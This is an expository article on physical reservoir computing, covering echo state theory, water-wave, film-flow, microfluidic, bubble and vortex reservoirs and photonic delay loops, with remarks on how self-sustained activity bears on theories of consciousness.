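# Physical reservoir computing in photonic, memristive and fluid substrates, and its bearing on theories of consciousness

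## What is a physical reservoir computer?

Reservoir computing is a way of processing signals that change over time, such as speech or a chaotic time series. The signal enters a fixed dynamical system, the reservoir, whose changing states carry a transformed record of recent input. A simple trained part, the readout, turns those states into the answer. The reservoir can be a network of artificial neurons simulated on a digital computer. A physical reservoir computer instead uses a real medium or device, whose physics transforms the signal. Researchers have used water, optical fibre, magnetic materials, soft robot arms and memristors, which are electronic elements whose resistance depends on past current or voltage.

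One of the first physical reservoir computers was a bucket of water. *Recent Advances in Physical Reservoir Computing* (Tanaka, Yamane and colleagues, 2018) describes how electric motors turned the input into ripples and a video camera recorded the surface. A software readout learned to recognise spoken digits from the recordings, and training changed nothing in the water.

Some reservoirs stay active after the outside signal stops, which makes them a test case for theories that tie consciousness to self-generated activity or to its physical causes.

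### The scheme in two equations

Antonik, Haelterman and Massar (2018), in *Brain-inspired photonic signal processor for periodic pattern generation and chaotic system emulation*, write the standard form. A reservoir has N internal variables, or nodes, and time moves in steps n:

xᵢ(n+1) = f( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(n) + bᵢ u(n) )

xᵢ(n) is the state of node i at step n, and u(n) is the input. The coefficient aᵢⱼ sets how strongly node j acts on node i, and bᵢ sets how strongly the input reaches node i. The designer draws both sets of coefficients at random, adjusts their overall size, and then keeps them fixed. The function f is nonlinear. Antonik and colleagues use a sine, while simulated reservoirs mostly use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Each state depends on the previous states, so it holds a trace of the latest input and increasingly distorted traces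 of earlier ones.

The readout is a weighted sum of the states:

y(n) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(n)

The readout has no memory, so any information about past inputs that the output depends on must be present in the reservoir's states at step n. Training changes only the weights wᵢ.

Te Vrugt (2025), in *An introduction to reservoir computing*, explains why a linear readout is enough with an example of stars and circles scattered over a flat sheet so that no straight line separates them. If a suitable rule lifts the points into a third dimension, a flat plane can separate them. A reservoir with hundreds of nodes performs a similar lift on the recent history of the signal. This requires nonlinearity, because if f were linear, every state would be a weighted sum of past inputs, and the readout could only produce another weighted sum of them. Tanaka and colleagues list nonlinearity among four requirements for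 a physical reservoir. The others are a large number of independent signals, a memory that fades, and responses that differ for different inputs without amplifying noise.

### Why training is a regression

To train the readout, an engineer runs the reservoir on an input for which the right output is known, records the states, and looks for the weights that bring y(n) closest to the target. The weights only multiply recorded numbers. The squared error is therefore a quadratic function of the weights, a bowl whose lowest point a formula finds in one go. Abbas, Abdel-Ghani and Maksymov (2024), in *Classical and Quantum Physical Reservoir Computing for Onboard Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the usual version, ridge regression:

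W = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + βI)⁻¹

The columns of X are the recorded states, the columns of Y are the targets, I is the identity matrix, and β is a small constant that stops the weights from growing too large.

Training the internal coefficients aᵢⱼ is much harder, because each one acts again at every step and the effect of a small change compounds. Te Vrugt mentions that, as a result, a gradual adjustment can abruptly change the kind of behaviour the network shows, which disrupts the search for good coefficients, and that every trial adjustment requires running the dynamics again. Reservoir computing avoids both problems by keeping the internal coefficients fixed.

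### Echoes and liquids

Two groups arrived at this scheme independently. Jaeger, working from mathematics and engineering, showed in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (2001) that under certain conditions the state of a recurrent network depends only on its input history. The state is then a kind of echo of the input, and a desired output can be built by combining the echoes from different nodes. In his first example, a network of 100 nodes received a sine wave and had to output half its seventh power, a wave with sharper peaks and long flat stretches. Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100, and fitted the output weights to the rest. The mean squared error on a test run was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling a sine cannot produce that shape, but the random connections had distorted the sine differently at each node, and the regression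 found a combination of these signals that matched the target. Three years later, Jaeger and Haas applied echo state networks to a benchmark in predicting a chaotic series in *Harnessing nonlinearity* (2004), and improved on the accuracy of earlier techniques by a factor of 2400.

Maass, Natschläger and Markram wanted to know how small circuits in the cortex cope with a continuous stream of input. Their paper *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002) compares such a circuit to a liquid with pebbles dropping into it. The liquid has only one resting state, so it can't store information in different stable states as some networks do, but its ripples at any moment carry information about the pebbles that have fallen so far. Their model, the liquid state machine, pairs a "liquid" of simulated spiking neurons with readouts that have no memory.

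In one test, Maass and colleagues fed a circuit of 135 neurons a one-second train of spikes. The train had four segments, each a noisy copy of one of two templates. When the train ended, separate readouts had to identify the template used for each segment. The readouts recovered information about segments several hundred milliseconds old, even though later input had passed through the same neurons and a single neuron's time constant was only 30 milliseconds.

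Maass and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, such machines can approximate any computation whose memory of the input fades, provided that the liquid separates different inputs and the readout is flexible enough. The theorem does not depend on what the liquid is made of or whether anyone designed it for the task, so it removes the reason for thinking that the reservoir must be a network of neurons. It does not guarantee that a particular reservoir will work well. The name "reservoir computing" was later given to both lines of work.

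### The echo state property

A reservoir is of little use if its state depends on how the run began. *The internal model principle in reservoir computing* (2026) makes the echo state property a key requirement, which means that the reservoir must lose all trace of its initial condition under any input in the allowed range. Two copies of such a reservoir, started in different states and given the same input, end up in the same state.

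One node is enough to see how it works. Take the state equation with f = sin and no input:

x(n+1) = sin(a x(n))

With a = 0.5 and a starting value of 0.8, the node's next values are 0.39, 0.19, 0.10 and 0.05. It decays to zero from any starting value because the sines of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves do, so the gap between two copies of the node at least halves at each step. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the gap remains. The gap shrinks in the same way when both copies receive the same input inside the sine, so the node has the echo state property with or without an input signal.

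With a = 1.2, small states grow instead. The sine of a number near zero is almost the number itself, so each step multiplies a small state by about 1.2. From a start of 0.1, the values climb through 0.12, 0.14 and 0.17 and pass 0.5 at the tenth step. The sine flattens as the state grows, and the node settles near 0.86, where x = sin(1.2x). A start of −0.1 leads to −0.86. The state keeps its starting sign for as long as the node runs undisturbed, so without input the node lacks the echo state property.

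The input can restore the property. Jaeger gives the example of a single tanh node with a weight of 2, which has two stable states when the input is zero. If the input always lies between 3 and 4, it pushes the node so far to one side that the starting state no longer matters. So whether a reservoir has the property depends on the range of its inputs. For whole networks, a is replaced by the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of coefficients aᵢⱼ. Jaeger proved that a tanh network with a spectral radius above 1 cannot have echo states if zero is among its permitted inputs. He had no general proof for networks below 1, but every standard one he tried had echo states.

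### Driven and autonomous operation

A reservoir is driven while it receives an outside signal. An autonomous run is a period in which it receives no outside signal, though it may still receive power. The distinction between signal and power hardly matters for an equation, but a physical node that multiplies small states by 1.2 needs something like an amplifier, which needs a power supply.

A node that stays at 0.86 is active only in a minimal sense. More interesting self-sustained activity has structure that continues throughout the autonomous run, such as a rhythm or chaotic variation. Even one node can produce a rhythm, since with a = −1.2 it ends up alternating between 0.86 and −0.86 indefinitely.

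The node with a = 1.2 stays active through its internal gain. Output feedback can also keep a reservoir active without an outside signal. The designer feeds the readout's output back into the reservoir, so y(n−1) replaces u(n). Antonik and colleagues train their reservoir on a known series to predict the next value from the current one, then replace the input with the reservoir's own predictions and let it run. Stepney (2024), in *Physical reservoir computing*, uses the word "autonomous" only for this arrangement.

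In one of the simulations in his 2001 report, Jaeger trained a network of 400 nodes to play "The House of the Rising Sun", coded as a cycle of 48 numbers. The network fit the melody to machine precision, but running on its own, it played the tune for a while and then drifted into something unrelated. Training had enabled it to follow the melody but not to return to it after a slight error. Jaeger then added random noise of at most 0.001 to the fed-back signal during training. The fit got worse, but the melody became stable, and the network settled into it even from a somewhat wrong start. He had no rigorous explanation for why the noise helped. He did show that this stability requires nonlinearity, because a linear network that can play a melody can play it equally well at any volume, so it would not return to the right volume after an error.

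The spectral radius of that network was about 0.91. With the feedback cut and no input, its activity would have died away like that of the node with a = 0.5. A reservoir can thus have the echo state property and still be part of a machine that sustains its own activity, because that activity depends on the whole loop through the readout. In a physical reservoir computer, the readout is often a separate digital machine, which matters for determining what sustains the activity.

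### When a medium replaces the equations

Stepney explains that a material can replace the network because training treats the reservoir as a black box and performance does not depend much on how the nodes connect. A simple ring does well, for example. The state equation describes just one example of a nonlinear system that responds to input and loses energy or information over time. Most materials are also systems of this kind, so the medium does not need to contain anything resembling a neuron.

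In a physical reservoir, no one sets the coefficients aᵢⱼ. The readout can use only what the instruments measure, which may be a small part of the medium's state or even a single quantity. When there is only one quantity, engineers use a delay loop, which treats successive moments as if they were separate nodes. Both the measurements and the medium are noisy. The medium's natural speed also has to suit the signal. If the medium is too fast, it relaxes before the next input arrives, and if it is too slow, it barely responds. Natural speeds range from billions of cycles a second or more in light and magnets to less than one in some mechanical structures.

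Stepney, in work with Horsman and others, gives a criterion for when a physical system computes rather than just evolves. It requires an agreed way of translating between physical and abstract states. The system computes if letting it evolve and then translating its final state gives the same result, within a stated tolerance, as translating its initial state and doing the calculation. This criterion excludes the rock that philosophers have argued could count as computing any function, because the person decoding the rock does all the computing.

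Many papers on "physical" reservoirs report simulations of a medium. Abbas and colleagues distinguish theoretical studies, which replace the network equation with a differential equation for the medium and solve it, from experimental studies, which use measured traces of the medium itself. For example, Cui, Nakajima and Aihara (2026), in *Optimal Memory Encoding Through Fluctuation-Response Structure*, demonstrate a method on a "spin-wave physical reservoir", a strip of magnetic material along which disturbances travel, but they obtained its states by integrating an equation numerically. *Beyond density snapshots* (2026), another recent study of an unconventional reservoir, is likewise "theoretical and numerical". Simulation is a good way to design a device, and for an engineer the difference may be small if the model is accurate. The difference is large for anyone who wants to know whether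 the material itself matters.

Suppose that a physical reservoir sustains its own activity, and that a program solves the equations describing it. At every step, the program's values match the reservoir's measured states to within instrument error. Computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness whatever performs it, gives no reason to attribute consciousness to one and not the other, provided that both perform the same computation.

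Two other families of theory make the question harder. One, the closed-system theories, holds that consciousness is activity the brain generates itself, which the senses only modulate. For these theories, the autonomous run is the most relevant case, and it is less clear whether they require a particular kind of matter.

Causal-structure theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, whatever its outward behaviour. The best-developed of them, integrated information theory, identifies an experience with a system's cause-effect structure, so any consciousness in a computer would depend on the chip that runs the program, not on the states the program describes.

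## How does a tank of water or another fluid compute?

Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka of the University of Sussex built the bucket computer in 2003. Maass and colleagues had used a liquid as an analogy for a circuit of neurons, and Fernando and Sojakka replaced the neurons with actual water. According to List of Physical Visualizations' *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket*, their "liquid brain" was a transparent tank above an overhead projector, and four LEGO motors shook the tank.

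The input was the electric signal that drove the motors. Maksymov (2023), in *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves*, explains that the motors made waves at eight places across the tank, and that the waves crossed to form an interference pattern. The projector shone light through the water, and the ripples bent the light so that the pattern appeared on a screen as bright and dark patches. A camera filmed the pattern at 320 × 240 pixels and five frames a second. A program removed noise from each frame and condensed it into a shorter list of numbers, the reservoir states. The readout was a perceptron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

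### Why ripples can solve XOR

Fernando and Sojakka first gave the tank XOR, a problem that a perceptron can't solve alone. XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose a perceptron receives the inputs a and b directly, as zeros and ones, and answers "true" when w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold θ. It must answer "false" when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must answer "true" when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so any perceptron that gets the other three cases right wrongly answers "true" when both inputs are 1.

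In the tank, each motor represented one input. The four input combinations were still water, waves from the left motor, waves from the right motor, and waves from both. When both motors are on, their waves reinforce each other where crest meets crest and cancel where crest meets trough.

Interference alone is not enough. If the two waves simply add, the height at every point with both motors on is the sum of the heights with each motor on separately, and any weighted sum of heights leads to the same contradiction as before. Something between the motors and the perceptron therefore has to respond nonlinearly.

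A squared quantity shows how this helps. Let the left motor alone produce a height h₁ at some point at some moment, and the right motor alone a height h₂. If the readout receives the square of the height, then with both motors on it receives

(h₁ + h₂)² = h₁² + h₂² + 2h₁h₂

The last term appears only when both motors run, and a weighted sum of a and b has no such term. At a point where the waves cancel exactly, h₂ = −h₁, so the four cases give 0, h₁², h₁² and 0. The water has already computed XOR there, and a perceptron needs only one weight to read it off. Exact cancellation is rare in a real tank, but a perceptron that receives many points can combine partial cancellations.

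The perceptron solved XOR from the pictures of the water. A student group at the Technical University of Berlin rebuilt the apparatus two decades later, and *Physical Reservoir Computing: AI in a bucket of water* (Yadav and Ghorbani, 2024) reports that the rebuilt version solved XOR "with high accuracy" after the group had tried different motor positions and water levels. Neither result shows whether the nonlinearity came from the water or from the rest of the apparatus. Strong ripples interact, so their heights do not simply add. But ripples also act as lenses, which makes brightness a complicated function of height, and the program that processes the frames can add more nonlinearity.

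Fernando and Sojakka then turned to speech. They took recordings of one person saying "zero" and "one", twenty of each, split each recording into frequency bands and used the strengths of the bands to drive the motors. A perceptron trained on the pictures of the water classified about 99% of the recordings correctly, against about 75% for a perceptron trained directly on the sound data. These figures are for the recordings used in training. They show that the water made the two words easier to separate, but a readout with many weights can fit a few dozen examples and still fail on new ones.

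Fernando and Sojakka also compared the water with a brain. They used neural complexity, a measure that Giulio Tononi and colleagues had devised for nervous systems before Tononi developed integrated information theory. Maksymov reports that the connectivity they inferred between points on the surface increased with the number of motors running, and that the water did not become chaotic even with all of them on. This matters for computing because tiny differences in the starting state of a chaotic reservoir grow and obscure the effect of the input. The connectivity result is weaker evidence that the water resembles a brain. Two patches of water can move together because the same motor shakes both, so their moving together doesn't show that they affect each other, and integrated information theory is about such effects.

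### Where the memory comes from

Most reservoir tasks require memory, unlike XOR, where both inputs arrive at once, and waves in a bucket die out quickly. In The Conversation, Maksymov gives this as the reason for switching to solitary waves, which are single humps that keep their shape as they travel because nonlinear effects in the medium balance its tendency to spread them out. Similar waves run down the bowl of a drinking fountain.

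Maksymov and Pototsky (2023), in *Reservoir computing based on solitary-like waves dynamics of film flows*, built such a reservoir in the laboratory. A pump sent a film of tap water about a millimetre thick down a metal plate tilted by 3 degrees. The input controlled the pump. In one test, the input was a random string of zeros and ones, with a quarter-second pulse for each 1 and a quarter-second gap for each 0. A fluorescent dye made the waves glow under ultraviolet light, and a camera recorded the brightness, which varied with the thickness of the film. This gave a single signal, so Maksymov and Pototsky sampled it at short intervals to obtain 40 states.

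They measured the memory with a standard test. For each delay k, a separate readout learns to reproduce the input from k steps ago, and r(k) is the correlation between its output and the true value. The memory capacity is the sum

MC = Σₖ r²(k)

A reservoir that reproduced the last ten inputs perfectly and nothing earlier would score 10, and the maximum score is the reservoir's number of states. The film scored 13.4 out of a possible 40. At a quarter of a second per input, that equals a little over three seconds of perfect recall, although the film's recall fades gradually.

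The memory arises because large solitary waves travel faster than small ones and absorb them when they catch up. Maksymov and Pototsky simulated three pulses of increasing size on a film 0.7 millimetres thick. The second wave caught the first about a metre downstream, and half a metre further on all three had merged into one structure. A wave's shape therefore depends on the pulses that came before and after it. Maksymov and Pototsky took their measurements partway down the plate, because waves near the pump have not yet interacted, and those far downstream have merged so thoroughly that the separate pulses are hard to recover.

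These collisions are also nonlinear, unlike the passing of small ripples through one another. A second test showed this nonlinearity and also required memory. The readout had to report whether three successive earlier inputs contained an odd number of ones, which is XOR extended to three inputs. The film scored 12.4, while Maksymov and Pototsky give about 2 as typical of physical reservoirs. A follow-up paper, *Physical Reservoir Computing Enabled by Solitary Waves and Biologically-Inspired Nonlinear Transformation* (2024), reports more direct evidence. When the pump followed a pure sine wave at one cycle per second, the waves on the film also contained components at two, three and four cycles per second, which a linear medium could not have produced.

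The film was tested on predicting the next value, at each step, of the Mackey–Glass series, a chaotic benchmark generated by an equation with a delay. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as always guessing the average, the film's error was 0.00066, compared with 0.0015 for a classical statistical method and 0.000000175 for a simulated reservoir. The film's error was less than half that of the statistical method but nearly 4,000 times that of the simulated reservoir, which Maksymov and Pototsky attribute to noise in their measurements. The 2024 paper also reports free-running forecasts, but an outside signal kept driving the film while it made them.

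A microfluidic chip has a different kind of memory. *Insect-Wing Structured Microfluidic System for Reservoir Computing* (Clouse, Ramsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment with water-filled channels in a block of silicone rubber, copied from the vein network of a dragonfly wing. The inputs were small patterns on a grid of three rows and five columns, some of them shaped like letters. Each row controlled a pump for one colour of dye (red, green or blue), and each column lasted five seconds. A camera recorded the three colours at three places on the chip, which gave nine signals, and a program averaged them over time before passing them to the readout.

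The state of this reservoir is the distribution of dye in the channels. When one dye enters, it pushes out some of the dye already there, so the effect of a pump depends on what the other pumps have done. The dye stays where it is when all the pumps stop, so the chip's record of the input can last indefinitely and fades only as new input displaces it, whereas the tank's record fades with time. Whether the chip's memory is long or short depends on how often input arrives.

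Clouse and colleagues used 32 runs of the chip to train the readout to sort the patterns into eight types. On 48 other runs, it got about 88% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding 168 artificial training examples, made by adding noise to the real ones, raised its accuracy to 91%. The best model made four mistakes, three of them on versions of the letter N, whose signals resembled those of U. Each pattern has only 15 cells, so these scores alone do not show how much the chip contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison, like the one Fernando and Sojakka made, with a readout that works on the input directly.

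A reservoir based on a single bubble has hardly any memory. In *Reservoir Computing with a Single Oscillating Gas Bubble*, Abdel-Ghani, Abbas and Maksymov (2025) simulated a gas bubble in water with a resting radius of 0.8 micrometres. Sound at about 6.2 million cycles per second made the bubble swell and shrink, and the input set the pressure of the sound. The state was the bubble's radius, sampled at up to 50 moments for each input value. The nonlinearity comes mainly from the gas, whose pressure varies with the radius to the power of −4.2. Halving the radius therefore raises the pressure about eighteenfold, while doubling it lowers the pressure by the same factor, so the bubble resists compression much more strongly than expansion.

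At low sound pressures, the bubble repeats its motion every cycle of the sound. From about 330 kilopascals it repeats only every two cycles, from about 385 every four, and at around 400 its motion becomes chaotic. Abdel-Ghani and colleagues got their best results in the chaotic regime. The error was about 0.008 for predicting the next value of the Hénon map, a simple chaotic sequence. For distinguishing stretches of sine wave from stretches of square wave, the error was 0.068 with 6 states and 0.0009 with 16.

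These results depend on a step that reservoirs don't normally need. A chaotic bubble lacks the echo state property because its motion depends sensitively on its starting state, so in this regime Abdel-Ghani and colleagues reset it to the same state before every input. The reset makes its responses repeatable but removes any memory of earlier inputs, so the bubble acts as a fixed nonlinear function of a single number. Some tasks may need little more than that. For example, a single sample can often distinguish a square wave from a sine wave, because a square wave takes only two values and a sine wave takes many.

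### Why the best point lies just below vortex shedding

The reset is a crude example of the difficulty. A reservoir needs a lively, lasting response to its input, but its activity must not come to depend more on its own past than on that input. A simulation of flow past a cylinder shows most clearly where the balance lies.

In *Computing with vortices*, Goto, Nakajima and Notsu (2020) solved the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, for a two-dimensional flow past a cylinder. The input was the speed of the oncoming fluid, which changed at regular intervals to a new random value within 1% of its average. The states were the two velocity components and the pressure at 77 points behind the cylinder, 231 numbers in all. The equations are themselves nonlinear, because a moving fluid carries its own momentum.

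The behaviour of the flow depends on its Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. For a given fluid and cylinder, this number rises in proportion to the flow speed. At low Reynolds numbers, two vortices stay attached side by side behind the cylinder and grow longer as the flow speeds up. At a Reynolds number of about 45, this arrangement becomes unstable, and vortices break away alternately from each side in a regular rhythm. This transition from a steady state to a rhythm is a Hopf bifurcation. The rhythm needs only a steady flow and no varying signal, so it is self-sustained activity.

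Memory capacity rose as the flow approached the transition, reached about 9.6 at a Reynolds number of 40, and dropped sharply beyond the transition. Goto and colleagues found the same pattern in a family of harder tests, in which the correct output depends nonlinearly on past inputs and on its own past values. At a Reynolds number of 40, the flow did much better than a simulated 600-node reservoir on the three easiest versions, and better than a flow with no cylinder. It was only about as good as a simulated 10-node reservoir at reproducing past inputs unchanged.

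As the flow nears the transition, disturbances last longer and the attached vortices respond to the input over a larger area. A small disturbance changes roughly as e^(λt), where λ is negative while the flow is stable and rises towards zero as the transition approaches. If λ is −0.1 per time step, a disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 10 steps, and if λ is −0.01 this takes 100 steps. Each change in the input is such a disturbance, so it stays visible for longer near the transition. Goto and colleagues compared a point near the cylinder with one further downstream, and the downstream point became much more sensitive to the input as the vortices lengthened. More of the 231 numbers then carry useful information.

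Beyond the transition λ is positive, and small disturbances grow until the flow settles into its rhythm. The flow speed determines the strength and frequency of this rhythm but not its phase. Two copies of the flow can therefore shed vortices at the same rate but out of step, and a steady flow does not bring them back into step. A readout trained on one copy would then fail on the other. Goto and colleagues tested this by giving the same input to two copies with different histories. The copies converged below the transition, but from a Reynolds number of about 50 they generally did not, so the flow no longer had the echo state property.

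The flow computed best near the onset of a regular rhythm, where it was not chaotic. Goto and colleagues present this result as an alternative to the common view that computing works best at the edge of chaos. They caution that the link between the flow's stability and the echo state property holds for weak inputs and may fail for strong ones. This fits Jaeger's example of the node with two stable states, where a strong enough input removed the influence of the starting state. A 1% change in speed is probably too weak to control the timing of the vortices.

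The shedding flow still contains information, but less of it is about the input. In another test, Goto and colleagues used some of the flow's variables to predict the others. Beyond the transition, this worked better than using a simulated reservoir that received only the input, because vortices in one place carry much information about those nearby. The flow's activity then reflected itself more than the input. This is a defect in a driven reservoir, so the designer should stop just short of self-sustained activity.

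### Speed, repeatability and readout

Abbas and colleagues suggest that underwater drones could use the vortices from their own propellers as a reservoir. Speed is an obstacle to such uses, because most of the laboratory devices are slow. The film took four inputs a second in the memory test, and in the 2024 experiment Maksymov slowed the input signal to one or two cycles a second so that the waves could follow it. The dragonfly chip needs half a minute for one pattern. *A New Paradigm of Reservoir Computing Exploiting Hydrodynamics* (2023), which simulates waves in shallow water, estimates that a tank 10 centimetres wide would take a tenth of a second for one logical operation. Small bubbles are much faster, because a bubble's natural frequency rises as it shrinks. The simulated bubble would need only about 10 microseconds for an input, but no one has built it, and training a readout would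 require measuring its radius, or the sound it gives off, millions of times a second.

Repeatability varies from device to device. Clouse and colleagues sent the same pattern through their chip five times and got closely matching signals. On the film, small waves reflect from the lower edge of the plate, and the inlet does not release the water perfectly evenly. Maksymov and Pototsky suspect that these flaws explain why the film scored 0.96 instead of a perfect 1 at zero delay in the parity test. Bubbles are less repeatable. An earlier simulation used a cluster of 125 bubbles as the nodes of a reservoir, but Abdel-Ghani and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which the results were more reproducible with only a few.

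The readout is often what limits the device most. A film of water has a thickness at every point, but the equipment yielded at most 40 states. Maksymov expects that about 200 would make the film's forecasts much more accurate. On the dragonfly chip, the camera had trouble distinguishing blue dye from green. The simulated vortices avoid the problem because a program can look up the pressure at 77 points in the flow without disturbing it, while an experimenter would have to put sensors there or track particles in the water.

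The readout also uses power that the fluid does not. In the 2024 experiment, Maksymov ran the film using a microcontroller with 2 kilobytes of memory, and the whole apparatus used less than a watt. He compares this with more than 200 watts for the workstation that ran a simulated reservoir of 1,000 nodes, although a far cheaper computer could also have run the simulation.

In all of these devices, a fluid transforms the signal and something outside the fluid reads the result. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) contrasts them with a droplet that bounces on a vibrating liquid. Each bounce leaves waves on the surface, and the slope of those waves steers the droplet's next movement.

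## How does a loop of light compute?

A camera above a tank records many points of the surface at once, but a loop of light has only one convenient place to measure, the detector where the light arrives, so its states have to come one after another. Time multiplexing uses these successive states in place of the many elements of a network. It needs only a single nonlinear element and a delay line, which returns the element's output to it a moment later. In photonic versions the delay line is usually a spool of optical fibre.

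### One modulator and a spool of fibre

*Optoelectronic Reservoir Computing* (Paquot, Duport and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the first such machines, built in Brussels from standard telecommunications parts. A laser sends steady light into a Mach–Zehnder modulator, which splits the light in two, uses a voltage to delay one half slightly, and recombines them. The halves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay, so the brightness of the output varies as a sine of the voltage. The light then travels through 1.7 kilometres of fibre to a photodiode, which turns it back into a voltage. An amplifier strengthens this voltage, which drives the modulator again. The input is a second voltage, added just before the amplifier.

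Let x(t) be the brightness at time t, rescaled to run from −1 (dark) to 1 (brightest), and let T be the time for one round trip. Leaving out noise and a constant offset, the loop obeys

x(t) = sin( a x(t−T) + b v(t) )

Here v(t) is the incoming signal and b its strength. The gain a depends on how much light an attenuator lets through.

To prepare the input signal, a computer holds each value u(n) for roughly one round trip, divides that time into N equal slots, and multiplies the value by a different fixed random number Mᵢ in each slot. The numbers M₁ to M_N are called the mask. If the input is 0.5 and the mask begins 0.8, −0.3, 0.1, the modulator receives 0.4, −0.15 and 0.05 in the first three slots. Without the mask, every slot would receive the same signal and give the same response.

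Each slot is a virtual node. Its state xᵢ(n) is the brightness during slot i, and the readout uses it as it would use the state of a separate neuron. The same modulator produces every node's state in turn, so no component corresponds to any one node. Between rounds, the states are brighter and dimmer stretches of light travelling along the fibre. Whether these stretches count as separate causal units matters for integrated information theory, discussed later.

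Antonik and colleagues used a similar loop with about 1.6 kilometres of fibre. Light travels through glass at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, and they measured a round trip of 7.93 microseconds. Dividing that time among 100 nodes gives each about 79 nanoseconds, during which the light travels some 16 metres. Their electronics took around 200 million samples a second and averaged 16 of them for each node, which reduced the noise. A 10-kilometre spool lengthened the round trip to 49.2 microseconds and made room for 600 nodes. Each input value takes up about one round trip, so the machine could accept about 127,000 values a second with the short spool but only about 20,000 with the long one.

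### Why the light should return one slot late

Paquot and colleagues made the input period slightly shorter than the round trip, so that the N slots take up N/(N+1) of the loop. If the slots filled the loop exactly, light from slot i would return in slot i of the next round, and no node would influence another.

Take four slots and a loop that is five slots long. Light that leaves the modulator in slot 2 returns five slots later. Four of those bring it to slot 2 of the next round, and the fifth brings it to slot 3. In general, light from slot i−1 meets the new input in slot i, and the loop equation becomes

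xᵢ(n+1) = sin( a xᵢ₋₁(n) + b Mᵢ u(n) )

This is the general state equation of a reservoir with almost all the connections removed. Each node receives a signal only from its predecessor, so the nodes form a one-way ring. The first node receives the last node's state one step later than the rule implies, because in the example, light from slot 4 returns in slot 1 of the round after next.

For small signals the sine has almost no effect, which makes it easy to see what the ring adds. If the slots filled the loop exactly, following the signal back through earlier rounds would give

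xᵢ(n+1) ≈ b Mᵢ [ u(n) + a u(n−1) + a² u(n−2) + … ]

The bracket is the same for every node. A hundred nodes would provide a hundred multiples of one number, and no choice of weights could separate the latest input from the one before it. With the ring, the result is

xᵢ(n+1) ≈ b [ Mᵢ u(n) + a Mᵢ₋₁ u(n−1) + a² Mᵢ₋₂ u(n−2) + … ]

Each node mixes the past inputs in different proportions, so the regression can find weights that cancel all but the one needed. Larger signals also reach the curved part of the sine, which provides the products and powers of past inputs that nonlinear tasks require.

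The formula also shows how the memory fades. An input from k rounds ago is multiplied by aᵏ, and it is lost once noise obscures it. In the loop of Paquot and colleagues, the noise was about 3.5% of the light's intensity. As long as a is below 1, the loop has the echo state property, for the same reason as the single sine node. The size of the mismatch matters little unless the input period is a simple fraction of the round trip, such as one half or three quarters. In that case, the ring splits into groups of nodes that never interact.

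A slow element can also connect the nodes. If a slot is shorter than the element's response time, the element is still reacting to one slot when the next begins, so each state partly depends on the previous one. *Photonic machine learning implementation for signal recovery in optical communications* describes this as cross-talk between neighbours. If the slots are too short, however, the element barely reacts to any of them.

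### Faster and faster speech

Researchers have mostly compared these loops on 500 recordings of five women each saying the ten digits ten times. Before a recording reaches the reservoir, a program that imitates the inner ear splits it into 86 frequency bands, and the mask combines the bands into one signal.

The first delay-loop reservoir, in 2011, was an electronic circuit that used no light. It had 400 virtual nodes and misclassified one word in 500. Paquot and colleagues used 200 nodes and a loop almost a million times faster, and their system misclassified two words in 500. A word lasts about 60 input steps on average, so their loop took about half a millisecond to process each one.

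A 2013 system replaced the modulator with a semiconductor laser. Part of the laser's light returned through a fibre loop after 77.6 nanoseconds and altered what it emitted next, so the feedback did not have to pass through a detector and an amplifier. The loop held 388 nodes of 0.2 nanoseconds each. The system processed about 300,000 words a second and misclassified about one in 7,000. It also predicted the next value of a chaotic series with an error of about 10%, at 13 million values a second. Cutting the returning light by just over a third raised that error above 40%, which is good evidence that the loop supplied memory the task needed.

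Larger, Baylón-Fuentes and colleagues (2017), in *High-Speed Photonic Reservoir Computing Using a Time-Delay-Based Architecture*, processed about a million words a second. They encoded the signal in the phase of the light, and an interferometer converted the phase into brightness before the light reached the detector. One round trip took 63.33 nanoseconds and held 1,113 slots of about 57 picoseconds, each equivalent to roughly a centimetre of fibre. They fitted three successive input values into each round trip rather than one, with 371 nodes for each value. A word then took about 1.3 microseconds, and the error was 0.04%.

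Much of that accuracy came from a change in timing. When Larger and colleagues sampled the output at exactly the input rate, their best error was 1.3%. Changing the sampling interval by a few parts in ten thousand reduced the error to 0.04%. They found the same effect in simulation but could not explain it.

These error rates are a poor guide to which loop is best. One mistake in 500 words is 0.2%, so lower figures come from averaging over repeated trials, and the same five speakers recorded the training and test words. A linear readout applied directly to the ear model's output, with no reservoir, gets 94% of the words right. Larger and colleagues therefore tried a harder set with 326 speakers, including men and children. The linear readout alone got 40% of these words wrong, and adding the loop, now with 1,000 nodes per input, cut the error on new recordings to 8.9%. A simulated reservoir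 with up to 20,000 nodes gets about 1% wrong.

### What the loop contributes on other tasks

Paquot and colleagues also tested their loop on restoring a distorted radio signal. The message was a string of symbols, each with one of four values. It reached the receiver by several paths, so neighbouring symbols overlapped, and the receiver distorted it further and added noise. With 50 nodes and a signal about 630 times as powerful as the noise, the loop got about one symbol in 7,700 wrong. Earlier adaptive filters had made at least ten times as many errors, while a simulated reservoir had got between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 wrong. The loop's error rate is a rough figure, because each test run had only 6,000 symbols and many runs must have contained one error or none.

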